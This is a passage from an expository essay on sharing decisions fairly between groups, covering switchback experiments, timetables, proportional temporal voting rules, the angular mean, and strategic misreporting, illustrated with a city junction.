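The city can test its assumed carry-over length by running two experiments with different block lengths and checking whether the estimates agree. Bojinov and colleagues recommend more than 100 blocks for each experiment, and in their simulated example it took about 1,000 to detect that an assumed carry-over was too short. If commuting habits take two weeks to change, 100 blocks would last nearly four years, whereas 100 daily blocks for queues that clear every night would take just over three months. Switchbacks therefore work well for studying queues but poorly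 for studying habits. Holtz and colleagues raise the same objection to using them on Airbnb, where guests often return to the site for days or weeks before booking.

Some experiments alternate policies separately in different zones, which brings back the spillover between places. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) simulated such a test of ride prices with 500,000 potential ride requests, about a week's worth. As the time blocks grew longer, the error in a simple comparison of averages fell, but it never dropped below 70%. The paper attributes the remaining error to spillover between places, which longer blocks can't remove.

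### From a random experiment to a fixed timetable

All these experiments randomize to study an arrangement that is meant to avoid randomness. The city can't analyse its timetable as if it were a switchback experiment. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) excludes predetermined and cyclical schedules from its method. Under ABABA, B never runs for two consecutive weeks, so no weighting of the data can recover the value of a week of B that follows another week of B.

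Results from the experiment may not carry over to the timetable. Bojinov and colleagues assume that people don't react to future policies, which is reasonable for a passenger who doesn't know the next hour's price. But residents with a published timetable can plan around it. The experiment also compares permanent A with permanent B, while the city wants to know the value of alternating between them.

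To avoid both problems, the city can randomise timetables instead of weeks. It can give every borough the same published cycle and draw lots only for where each borough starts, or it can give some boroughs short blocks and others long ones. Residents can then plan ahead as they would under the final arrangement. The parties would have to accept a lottery during the trial, but every borough would still get its agreed shares.

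The city can estimate some spillovers without a lottery. If it runs A for 12 weeks and then B for 8, it can compare the first week of each block with the later weeks to estimate how much disruption a switch causes. Holidays or bad weather in those first weeks could distort this estimate, so the city needs several cycles. It can also count trips across the river to roughly estimate s, though this misses effects that aren't proportional to the number of trips.

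Researchers sometimes learn about spillover from changes companies make for other reasons. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied a change to drivers' pay at Lyft, using six months of hourly data for each zip code. As drivers worked more, riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. Such studies depend on knowing how the spillover spreads. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that without random assignment, the usual remedy of adjusting for each unit's own characteristics may not be enough, and that the spillover may change over time.

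### Choosing between a split and a timetable

Suppose drivers live north of the river and pedestrians live south of it. To estimate s for drivers, the city alternates between using A everywhere and using the proposed split, with A in the north and B in the south. The northern signals follow A in both cases, so any change in the drivers' payoff comes from the south. Drivers get 8 under A everywhere and 8 − 5s under the split.

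The city uses two-week blocks and drops the first week of each because travellers are still adapting. If the drivers' payoff varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 point, 25 blocks give a standard error of about 0.4 points. The experiment takes about a year, and halving the error would take four years.

Suppose drivers lose 1.7 points under the split. Dividing by 5 gives s = 0.34 with a standard error of 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.50. For simplicity, I assume s is the same for pedestrians, who would be better off with the split even if s were much higher.

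The alternative is the timetable with 12 weeks of A and 8 of B, which gives each group 5.9 points when a change of policy subtracts 1 point. The city can also combine the two, using the split for four-fifths of the time and A everywhere for the other fifth.

| s | Split: group 1 | Split: group 2 | Combination: each group | Timetable: each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
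| 0.34 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

At the central estimate, both groups prefer the split to the timetable. Group 1 would do worse under the split than under the timetable if s were above 0.42, which has about a 16% chance if the uncertainty is normally distributed around the estimate. The combination gives both groups at least as much as the timetable across the whole interval. It loses little to switching, because if each turn of A in the south lasts 12 weeks, the policy there changes only twice in 60 weeks. Group 2 gets about 0.7 points less than under the pure split at the central estimate, but group 1 no longer has to rely on s being low.

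More data would add little, because even knowing s exactly would raise group 1's expected payoff by only about 0.03 points a week if the city had to choose between the pure split and the timetable. If the estimate had been 0.55, the timetable would have been better than the combination for both groups, by about 0.1 points a week.

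## Sharing decisions by quota

A quota rule allocates individual decisions, rather than whole weeks or districts, by counting how many each party has won so far. It suits systems that make many small decisions, such as a traffic controller that chooses between waiting cars and pedestrians thousands of times a day.

### Why the rule has to count

A vote usually goes to the option with the most supporters. If the same 51% of voters agree on every decision, the other 49% never get their way. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, looked for rules that give each side a share of the decisions in proportion to its size.

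They built on a framework called perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020. In every round, each voter approves one or more options, and a rule picks a winner from the current votes and the record of earlier rounds. It doesn't know how people will vote later. A simple rule of this kind gives each voter a weight that depends on how often that voter has lost, and picks the option with the largest total weight. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes three of the properties that Lackner studied:

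- If everyone approves one option and never changes their mind, each option wins in proportion to its supporters.
- Nobody goes through a long dry spell, meaning many losses in a row.
- A round with an option that everyone approves doesn't affect the other rounds.

When opinions never change, sharing decisions reduces to sharing out seats. Lackner and Maly (2021) used the quota conditions for seats to distinguish between perpetual voting rules in *Perpetual Voting*.

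### What a group is owed

Opinions usually change from one decision to the next, and people who agree on one may disagree on another. Chandak and colleagues therefore wanted guarantees for every possible group, without naming the groups beforehand. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. If it makes up a quarter of the voters and agrees in 12 rounds, it is owed a quarter of 12, or three decisions. Fractions are rounded down.

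Two conditions are used to check whether a group got its share of the decisions. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that at least one member approves the decision in enough rounds, though it can be a different member each time. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that a single member approves enough decisions. Each condition also has a weak version that protects only groups whose members agree in every round.

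Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference with four voters and eight rounds:

| | Rounds 1 to 6 | Rounds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 approves | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 approves | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 approves | d | e |
| Voter 4 approves | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and agree on a in every round, so they are owed four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in only six rounds, so they are owed three. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f satisfies PJR because voter 1 or voter 2 approves each of the first four decisions. But each of these two voters approves only two decisions, although both would approve four if a were chosen in four rounds. EJR rules out this sequence. The sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a satisfies EJR, and every voter approves four decisions.

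### Three rules at a junction

Suppose three drivers and two pedestrians vote on each of the next five signal changes, and the two groups disagree every time. Chandak and colleagues studied three rules, all of which give the drivers three decisions and the pedestrians two, though not in the same order.

**Sequential Phragmén** goes back to a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision places a load of one unit on the voters who approve it, and the rule picks the option that leaves those voters with the lowest load. Winning the first decision would give each driver a load of 1/3 or each pedestrian a load of 1/2, so the drivers win. A second win would bring each driver to 2/3, so the pedestrians win the second decision at 1/2. The drivers win the third, and the fourth is a tie at a load of 1. If drivers win ties, the order is ABAAB, where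 A is a decision for the drivers and B is a decision for the pedestrians. The D'Hondt method gave the same order for weights of 3 and 2.

**The Method of Equal Shares** gives every voter a budget of 1. Each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of rounds, which is 1 here, and its supporters split the cost as evenly as their budgets allow. The rule picks the option whose supporters would each pay the least. Drivers would each pay 1/3 and pedestrians 1/2, so the drivers win the first three decisions, which use up their budgets. The order is AAABB, and the pedestrians are 1.2 turns short of their share before their first win.

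**Proportional Approval Voting**, based on an 1895 proposal by Thorvald Thiele, scores whole sequences. A voter who approves u of the decisions adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to the score, so each further win counts for less. Three decisions for drivers and two for pedestrians score 8.5, compared with 8.25 for four and one, and 8.17 for two and three. The order doesn't affect the score, so the city can choose ABABA.

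These rules set each group's share of decisions by its number of voters. If a city has negotiated shares of 3/5 and 2/5 for two groups, it can instead give them three votes and two votes, regardless of their sizes.

The quota should also leave out decisions on which the groups agree. Suppose that under Sequential Phragmén the drivers win the first decision and everyone approves the second. That brings every voter's load to 0.4, so the pedestrians lose the advantage of a lower load, and the drivers win the third decision as well.

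### What each rule needs to know in advance

The rules diverge more in the eight-round example. With ties going to the earlier letter, they produce these results:

| Rule | Must know in advance | Always satisfies | Decisions | Approved by voters 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Weak PJR, PJR | a d a d a d a a | 5, 5, 3, 3 |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of rounds | Weak PJR, weak EJR | a a a a d d e f | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
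| Proportional Approval Voting | Every vote in every round | All four conditions | a a d d d d a a | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Because voters 3 and 4 will stop agreeing after round 6, Proportional Approval Voting gives them four decisions by then, while one decision can still please both.

The proof that Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR uses the voters' loads. Suppose s of the n voters agree in k rounds and are entitled to ℓ decisions, but get fewer. Their combined load is then at most ℓ − 1, so their common option would raise them to a level of at most ℓ/s. The winning option in each of the k rounds must therefore also have had a level of at most ℓ/s. When no one in the group supports the winning option, its load falls on the n − s outsiders, and none of them can go above ℓ/s. Together they can take on at most k − ℓ units of load in such rounds. But there were at least k − ℓ + 1 such rounds, which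 is a contradiction.

Sequential Phragmén can still fail weak EJR. In an example with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters approve option c in every round, so weak EJR requires that at least one of them approve six or more of the decisions. The rule alternates between a and b, and each of the six approves only five decisions.

The Method of Equal Shares can underrepresent groups that agree only in early rounds. Suppose voter 1 approves a in the first three of six rounds and nothing afterwards, while voters 2 and 3 always approve b. Each supporter of b pays less than voter 1 would pay for a, so b wins the first three rounds. By the time voters 2 and 3 run out of money, voter 1 approves nothing in the remaining rounds, and so gets no decisions despite being owed one. Chandak and colleagues proved that the method satisfies PJR whenever the voters' budgets pay for every round.

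Lack of foresight can also make some voters worse off and no one better off. Suppose there are seven voters and seven rounds. Two voters agree on a in the first two rounds but never again, and the other five always approve b. Both Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares choose b five times and then give the two voters one decision each. Choosing a twice and then b five times would have given the two voters two decisions each, and the other five would still have had five.

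No rule that receives the votes round by round can always satisfy EJR, even if the number of rounds is known in advance. If the minimum group size in PJR were lowered by any fixed margin, however small, some cases would have no sequence of decisions that satisfied it, even with all the votes known in advance. It is not known whether a rule with no advance information can satisfy weak EJR, but showing that one can would solve a major open problem about electing committees. Under any proportional rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

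The city's case is easier because each contested signal change has only two options. All three rules then satisfy a stronger condition, under which a group large enough to be owed ℓ of all the decisions needs to agree in only ℓ rounds.

Proportional Approval Voting is hard to compute exactly. A quicker version, which also satisfies EJR, starts with any sequence and keeps changing single decisions as long as each change raises the score by enough. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) shows that some sequence always meets certain stronger conditions. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) adds a condition that implies EJR. Computers can quickly find a sequence that meets this condition and check whether a given sequence does, whereas EJR itself can't be checked quickly.

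### Rankings instead of approvals

Annotators who help train language models often rank several responses to a prompt instead of approving some of them. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the developer always trains on the response that the most annotators rank first, the model is trained only on the most concise responses.

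A ranking doesn't show which options a person approves of. Hazon and colleagues therefore required sequences of decisions to be proportional wherever the line between approval and disapproval falls in each ranking. This is much harder, and no version of EJR can be guaranteed. If the line can differ between voters and rounds, even weak PJR can be impossible. If voters take turns picking their first choice, a group may still fall short of PJR by some number of rounds, but no rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

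When each round has only two options, a rule that does not know future rounds in advance can give exact guarantees over every stretch of consecutive rounds. For example, if a new mayor started counting decisions on taking office, each group would have received at least the whole number of decisions it was owed since that day.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when every choice injures someone. The test used virtual democracy, in which a computer learns a model of each voter's preferences and uses the models to vote on new decisions.

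Each respondent had answered only 13 questions, too few for an accurate personal model, so the researchers trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses. They also trained a pooled model on 100 responses from each country, so that large countries wouldn't dominate it.

They then generated 100 decisions with 100 options each. The country models mostly ranked randomly chosen options alike, so the main test drew its options from the 500, out of a pool of 240,000, that the models ranked most differently. In each decision, each country's model approved the option it ranked highest. The researchers applied the three rules above and two of Lackner's, all of which aim at proportionality. For comparison, they also tested majority choice and always choosing the pooled model's top-ranked option.

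The pooled model and majority choice made the same decision in 84% of rounds and scored almost identically on every measure. Both agreed with the five proportional rules less often than with each other. All five had a much lower Gini index, which means countries' success rates were more equal, and they did better for the country at the 25th percentile.

The pooled model's training data gave every country equal weight, yet its decisions still followed the most common opinion. Balanced training data may therefore not produce a balanced compromise. The gap appeared in cases chosen for disagreement, so it would be smaller in ordinary use. Each country model also pools its own respondents, so minorities within a country may fare no better with the quota rules than without them.

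Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from American elections in 2022, treating each office or ballot measure as a round. In 41 districts of Shasta County, California, and 169 ballot types from Colorado, majority choice gave the most unequal results. Proportional Approval Voting made them more equal with almost no loss in average satisfaction. In simulations, letting voters take turns to choose gave the lowest average satisfaction because this method does not take into account which options would please several groups at once.

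### One fixed rule that gives everyone a share

A pooled model fails minorities partly because it always applies the same weights. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked whether any single fixed rule could do better. They studied rules that rank a batch of items by a score. In the city, the items could be the buses, cars and pedestrians waiting at a junction, and the score could be a weighted sum of features such as how many people are waiting and for how long. Each group's preferred weights form an arrow in the space of features. Only the arrow's direction matters, since doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged.

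A group's agreement with a rule is the share of pairs of items that the group and the rule rank in the same order. Suppose the features are spherically symmetric, meaning that items are equally likely to lie in any direction. Two weight vectors separated by an angle of θ degrees then agree on a share 1 − θ/180 of pairs.

The obvious compromise is the arithmetic mean of the groups' weights. The angular mean is instead the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows. If group 1 has 60% of the population and group 2 has 40%, their agreement with each compromise is as follows:

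| Angle between the groups | Arithmetic mean: group 1 | Arithmetic mean: group 2 | Angular mean: group 1 | Angular mean: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 87% | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 120° | 77% | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| 170° | 90% | 16% | 62% | 43% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

When the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority's weights cancel only part of the majority's, so the arithmetic mean still points in the majority's direction and the minority disagrees with every ranking. The angular mean lies 72° from the majority's direction and 108° from the minority's, which gives each group exactly its share.

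Baharav and colleagues proved that this works for any number of groups and features. A group with a share α of the population is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from the angular mean, so in the long run it agrees with the decisions on at least a share α of the pairs. If a group were further away, moving the mean to a certain point on the other side of the group's arrow would lower the sum of squared angles, so the original point couldn't have been the minimum. The angular mean has no known formula, but standard search methods that start from the arithmetic mean usually find it. A small error in the direction reduces agreement only slightly.

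### Why the shares don't hold in every batch

The guarantee holds only on average over many batches. With two opposed groups and two items, a fixed rule puts one item first, and one group disagrees completely. Larger batches don't solve this, because their items may lie almost on a straight line through the feature space, in which case two opposed groups rank them in opposite orders. A fixed set of weights must produce one of these two orders, so one group gets nothing.

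Baharav and colleagues measured how the worst-served group does in each batch, relative to its share, and averaged the results over batches. They proved that for batches of three or more, no fixed rule of this kind can always raise that average to a full share. The shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as lopsided batches become rarer. A rule that adjusts within each batch can avoid this shortfall. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, repeatedly picks the item with the most points and then reduces the weight of the voters who contributed to its score. It gives every group its share of pairs in every batch, rounded down.

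### Tests on three datasets

The team compared the rules on learned preferences from the Moral Machine (137 voters), a study of kidney allocation (404) and a food charity (19). Each voter counted as a separate group with an equal share. In the original data, voters mostly agreed, and the average angles between their preferences were 21°, 57° and 62°. All the rules did about equally well, and every voter got at least ten times a proportional share.

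To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters differed most. The figures below are the worst-served voter's long-run agreement divided by that voter's share.

| Two-feature data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |

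The angular mean met the condition on all three datasets, while the arithmetic mean fell short on two. With batches of ten, the angular mean also gave the worst-served voter in each batch at least a full share on average. It remained proportional when the items weren't spherically symmetric.

These multiples make the angular mean look better than it is, because one voter's share among 404 is only about 0.25%. In the kidney data, 3.3 shares means the worst-served voter agreed with less than 1% of the comparisons. Proportional Sequential Borda raised that voter's agreement to about 19%, so the restriction to fixed weights can leave some voters much worse off.

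A final test used small samples chosen for their widely separated clusters of opinion. As the samples grew, the angular mean's multiple rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the worst-served voter's rate of agreement held steady. The arithmetic mean's multiple stayed near 1 or below, so that voter's rate of agreement kept falling.

### Whether a timetable is needed at all

The city could instead run each group's own weights in turn, for 60% and 40% of the time. With two groups, this gives exactly the same rates of agreement as the angular mean. At 120°, for example, group 2 agrees with everything during its own turns and with a third of the pairs during group 1's, which averages 60%. A single fixed rule can therefore match the agreement rates of a lottery or timetable between two rules, because the cases vary and its decisions suit each group in some of them. The fixed rule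 also needs no handovers, no order of turns and no memory in the controller.

Counting pairs ignores how much each pair matters to a group. A group's stake in a pair can be measured by the difference between the two items' scores under the group's own weights. At 120°, the angular mean gives the majority 83% of its total stake and the minority 65%, while the timetable gives them 70% and 55%. Both groups do better under the angular mean because each wins more of the comparisons it cares about. At 180°, the angular mean gives them 65% and 35%, and the timetable gives them 60% and 40%. The minority wins 40% of the pairs under the angular mean, but these tend to be pairs that matter less to it.

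In that extreme case, the angular mean also puts most of its weight on features that neither group cares about, so whether a pedestrian goes first might depend mainly on the width of the street. Residents could reasonably find that harder to accept than taking turns.

A fixed rule also doesn't compensate if the mix of cases changes and group 2 starts losing more often, whereas Sequential Phragmén would soon favour group 2. The fixed-rule approach also needs a stream of varied decisions that a score can rank. It can't help a city choose between two complete, verified policies unless engineers build and verify a third. But for a controller that already ranks requests by a score, adjusting how it averages the groups' weights is a much smaller change than introducing a timetable.

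### What proportionality costs

Giving decisions to smaller groups can lower the total number of approvals. In the junction example, majority choice would please three drivers five times, for a total of 15, while the quota pleases three drivers three times and two drivers twice, for a total of 13. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) calculates how large this loss can be. The price of a condition is the worst-case ratio of the highest total possible without it to the highest total possible with it.

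Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 rounds. Ten voters always approve the same option, and each of the other 90 approves only an option that nobody else approves. Choosing the shared option every time gives 1,000 approvals. If every voter must win at least once, the other 90 options take up 90 rounds, leaving ten for the shared one and a total of 190 approvals. The requirement therefore reduces total approvals by a factor of more than 5. Teh proved that when there are as many rounds as voters, each of the conditions he studied can reduce the total by a factor of at least half the square root of the number of voters.

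Longer horizons help only with the weakest condition, justified representation, which requires one win for any group large enough to be entitled to one. With 1,000 rounds for the same 100 voters, the 90 private wins barely reduce the total number of wins, and the highest possible total is at most 1.09 times the total under this condition. PJR entitles each of the 90 voters to ten wins instead of one. The total is then 1,900 instead of 10,000, and the ratio is as high as before.

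These are worst cases involving many people who agree with nobody else. The American ballots, where proportionality caused almost no loss, are probably a better guide to places where people's opinions overlap. In the traffic example, proportionality doesn't reduce the total payoff either, because the payoffs add up to 12 under both A and B.

Teh also proved that finding the proportional sequence with the highest total is NP-complete, even if preferences never change. But the problem is manageable if voters fall into a few types whose members always vote alike, at least when no combination of types is entitled to many wins. For a city with two groups and two options, simple arithmetic is enough.

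### Rules that limit changes

A quota rule may change the outcome in almost every round, which is a problem when changes are disruptive. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) studies votes in which the current winner faces a new challenger in each round. Voters and candidates have positions in a space, and each voter prefers the closer candidate. The paper compares the voters' total distance from the current winner with their total distance from the best candidate so far.

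Under simple majority rule, a series of narrow wins can lead further away from the best candidate. After T rounds, the total distance can be up to 2T − 1 times the minimum. A rule that favours the current winner by requiring a challenger to win a large majority reduces this to the order of √T. No deterministic rule can do substantially better if voters only report which of the two candidates they prefer.

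A lottery can keep the expected total within 3 times the minimum by using a form of random dictatorship, in which chance decides whose preference counts. The bound rises to 5 times if an opponent can choose challengers after seeing who has won. Better records can again provide much of the benefit of chance. If voters rank all the candidates so far, a deterministic rule can stay within about 4.2 times the minimum while still choosing only between the current winner and the challenger.

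Fujii and colleagues measured total distance rather than proportionality, and the two aims can conflict. If a change needs a three-quarters majority, a group with 40% of the votes can block changes but never make one on its own. In *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change*, Zech, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) looked for a second committee that wins under a given voting rule and overlaps as much as possible with the first. Finding such a committee is computationally easy when the winners are the candidates with the most approvals, but hard under Proportional Approval Voting.

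The city can more simply lengthen the blocks, as with a timetable. If Sequential Phragmén assigns four weeks at a time, each group still gets its share of the blocks.

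## Misreporting, timing and refused turns

A quota rule counts how often each side has won but relies on people to report what they want, so residents who understand the rule can exaggerate. Under a timetable, they can also save up their trips for a week that suits them, or refuse to hand over when their turn ends. The remedies sometimes conflict, because longer turns make trips harder to time but make refusing to hand over more tempting.

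### Rationing strong claims

Suppose the junction controller asks both groups how strongly they feel about each contested signal change, and favours whichever reports the stronger feeling. Both groups will always answer "strongly", so the controller will learn nothing. Jackson and Sonnenschein solve this in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007) by limiting how often each party may make each claim.

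In their example, two groups each favour or oppose a proposal, either strongly (2 points) or mildly (1 point), and all four attitudes are equally likely. With a single decision, neither group will admit to a mild preference, so the best fair method is to vote and toss a coin if they disagree. With two linked decisions, each group must call one of its preferences strong and the other mild. Suppose group 1 strongly favours the first proposal and mildly favours the second, while group 2 mildly opposes the first and strongly opposes the second. If each decision were settled by a coin toss, then a quarter of the time each group would win only the decision it cares less about. Under the ration, each group does best to name the decision it cares more about, and it wins that one.

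The ration still causes some mistakes, because a party that feels equally strongly about both decisions has to misreport how strongly it feels about one of them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) calculated the error rate when the parties disagree and one cares more. A coin toss picks the wrong party half the time. With two linked decisions, the chance of a mistake is zero if both parties have one strong and one mild preference, 1/4 if only one party does, and 1/2 if neither does. The average is 1/4, half the error rate of the coin toss.

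The general mechanism links K decisions. If strong feelings arise half the time, each party gets K/2 strong claims and must use them all, and the controller acts as if every claim were true. A party that exaggerates one case must therefore understate another. This swap doesn't change the other party's expected outcome, because that party still faces the same mix of claims. So if the swap helped the liar, the decision rule could have been improved for one party without hurting the other, which is impossible if the rule was already efficient ex ante.

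A party that is as truthful as the ration allows also gets close to its intended payoff, whatever the other party does. In the two-strength example, it has to misstate about 0.4√K cases on average, which is 4 cases when K is 100 and 40 when K is 10,000. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* that the original paper's bound on the number of lies was too tight. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the fraction of lies still approaches zero as K grows.

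A junction involves enough decisions for this to work well, but the city has to know how often each group actually feels strongly. If drivers feel strongly about 70% of contested changes and their ration is 50%, they must understate 20 cases in every 100. If the city bases the rations on past claims, both groups have a reason to exaggerate those claims. The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent across decisions, but drivers' urgent cases cluster in the rush hour. A daily ration could run out by nine in the morning, so the city would need separate rations for different hours.

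With three or more parties, some could coordinate their claims against another, so Jackson and Sonnenschein add a check for suspicious patterns in the claims. The mechanism replaces suspicious claims with random ones, so it is no longer fully deterministic.

Parties can also bid for decisions with artificial money. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) describes a result by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer for repeated auctions in which each party has a budget of credits. However the others behave, each party can secure at least half of its ideal utility, which is the most it could get from its fair share of the rounds. Some shortfall would occur even without strategic bidding, because parties sometimes want the same rounds. If two parties each want a telescope in a random half of all rounds, nobody wants it in a quarter of them, so together they can get at most 75% of their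 combined ideal utility. With many parties, that limit falls to about 63%.

### Lying about patience

To build a timetable that exploits differences in patience, the city has to ask the parties how patient they are. It can't limit how often a party makes that claim, because each party makes it only once.

Under divide and choose, a group can gain by lying about its patience. If the impatient group 1 divides the years honestly, it averages 5.5 points a week. If it claims a discount factor of 0.94 instead of its true 0.6, its first basket holds years 1 to 11 and a few much later years. Group 2 prefers the other basket, so group 1 gets A for the first eleven years and averages nearly 8 points. Group 2 averages 6.8, less than if group 1 had been honest. Group 1 can only do this safely if it knows roughly how patient group 2 is.

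Mackenzie and Komornik proved that the problem goes beyond divide and choose. Suppose two parties have constant discount factors of at least 1/2. No rule can guarantee both of them half the total value by their own measures and also make honesty always their best choice. The proof compares three pairs of reports:

1. Both parties report 0.5. One must get the first slot and the other all the later ones. Say party 1 gets the first slot.
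2. Party 2 reports 0.52 instead. It now values the first slot at only 0.48, so party 1 must still get that slot. Party 2 must get every later slot, because otherwise it would do better to report 0.5.
3. Party 1 reports 0.51, and values the first slot at 0.49. It can't get that slot and something more, because a party with a true factor of 0.5 would then gain by reporting 0.51. So party 2 gets the first slot, and party 1 needs all of slots 2 to 6 to reach half. But party 2 values those five slots at slightly more than half, so what is left for party 2 is worth less than half.

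Round-robin lacks the exact guarantee, but its order is fixed, so the groups have nothing to misreport. They can gain by misreporting if some weeks matter more than others and they choose their own. Suppose group 1 likes a week in December best and one in June second best, and knows that group 2 wants only the June week. Group 1 can pick June first and still get December next. A city that wants honest answers should probably set the order itself rather than let the groups choose.

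### Voting against what you want

Proportional voting rules have a similar weakness. In *Online Temporal Voting*, Borodin and Lueger (2026) distinguish between immediate and later gains from misreporting. Under Sequential Phragmén, and under the Method of Equal Shares if it stops when no option is affordable, a voter can't improve the current decision by misreporting but can gain in later rounds by pretending to have lost.

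In a two-round example of Sequential Phragmén with three voters, all three approve option a in the first round, and each takes on a load of 1/3. In the second round each voter wants a different option, and the third voter loses the tie-break. If the third voter had claimed to want b in the first round, a would still have won, but the other two would have carried loads of 1/2 each. The third voter, with no load, would then have won the second round.

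Leaving unanimous decisions out of the count doesn't prevent this at the junction. Suppose everyone wants an ambulance to go first, but the two pedestrians vote against it. The decision no longer looks unanimous, so the three drivers carry its whole load. The pedestrians then win two of the next four contested changes instead of one. The controller can guard against this by using its sensors to work out who benefits from a change, but people can fool sensors too, for instance by pressing the crossing button and walking away.

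Borodin and Lueger also asked how much protection groups keep when people lie. If only one voter lies for gain, any group owed at least one decision still gets one. If everybody lies, a large group may be guaranteed only what a single member is owed. They don't know whether any actual rule does that badly. They also don't know of a proof that every proportional rule for sequences of decisions can be manipulated, although Dominik Peters has proved this for committee elections.

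Under one rule, no voter can ever gain by lying. Voters take turns in a fixed order, and the rule picks something that the voter whose turn it is approves. Nobody else's vote counts in that round, and the chooser has no reason to lie. Over a short run, the rule can miss whole groups, but after q complete rotations every group has at least q/(q + 1) of what proportional justified representation guarantees it, which is 90% after nine. With three drivers and two pedestrians in alternating order, the rule produces ABABA. In exchange for removing the incentive to lie, it ignores how strongly people feel.

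### Waiting for the right week

Residents who never say anything false can still choose when to travel. Suppose each week would normally have 100 car trips, and a fifth of them can move by a week. Under ABABA, each B week loses 20 trips and each A week gains about 13. Policy A then runs for 60% of the time but applies to 68% of the trips, and traffic during its weeks is heavier than the traffic the groups bargained over.

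Longer turns reduce the shift toward A. With 12 weeks of A followed by 8 of B, only trips in the first and last weeks of B can reach an A week by moving one week, so A's share of trips rises only to 62%. The city could also aim for A to handle 60% of trips instead of 60% of weeks. If it alternated A and B weekly, a fifth of the B trips would still move, which would raise A's share of trips from 50% to 60%.

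The problem is worse when the policies differ over what they permit. If an AI assistant alternates weekly between helping with certain borderline security questions and refusing them, a user who can wait always gets help, so for that user the compromise is no different from the permissive policy. Drawing lots for each request would restrict users even less, because a user with a 3/5 chance of help on each try has a 94% chance of getting it within three tries.

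The company could attach the decision to the request, so that a question refused once stays refused when the same user asks again. It could also assign each account to one policy, though some people would open a second account, just as some change their apparent country. If neither method works, the parties should bargain over a single rule for those questions and reserve the timetable for behaviour where users gain little by waiting.

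### Predictable and random enforcement

Economists have studied when it helps to keep a schedule secret, mostly in connection with policing. For example, suppose a safety inspector can't visit every warehouse every week. A warehouse saves 3 points each week it neglects safety, but is fined 10 points if the inspector visits that week.

| Share of weeks with a visit | Published rota | Secret random visits |
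|---|---|---|
| Two in five | Safe two weeks in five | Safe every week (expected fine 4) |
| One in five | Safe one week in five | Never safe (expected fine 2) |

Keeping visits secret works only if there are enough of them to make the expected fine larger than the saving from breaking the rules. Edward Lazear made this argument using speeding as an example in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If there are only a few police, announcing where they are works better, because drivers will at least slow down there. Secrecy makes drivers slow down everywhere if there are many police or fines are high.

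Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd combined the two approaches in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010). In their model, police can do best by concentrating enforcement in periods they choose arbitrarily and making those periods visible. They found support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding.

The city could do something similar by drawing the order of weeks at random and announcing each week's policy a few days ahead. Commuters and bus companies would have time to adjust, but a haulier who books lorries a month ahead couldn't aim for A weeks. If the totals are fixed, someone who keeps count can still predict the end of each cycle. The predictable part averages 1.5 weeks in a five-week cycle with three weeks of A, and only about two weeks in a fifty-week cycle with thirty weeks of A. But halfway through the longer cycle, the number of A weeks so far is typically 1.7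 away from its target, so the secrecy brings back some of the unevenness that the timetable was meant to remove.

Even then, random timing helps only against people who must commit in advance. If a delivery can wait until the morning, the driver can read the announcement before deciding.

### What happens if nobody agrees to the handover

Group 1 is most tempted to refuse just after its own turn, when it faces a stretch of B. Its gain from refusing depends on which policy runs during the dispute. If the city goes back to the old signals, group 1 has no reason to refuse, because those are worse for it than B. If A continues, group 1 gets 8 a week for as long as it can prolong the dispute, which is more than it would get from any timetable that averages 6.

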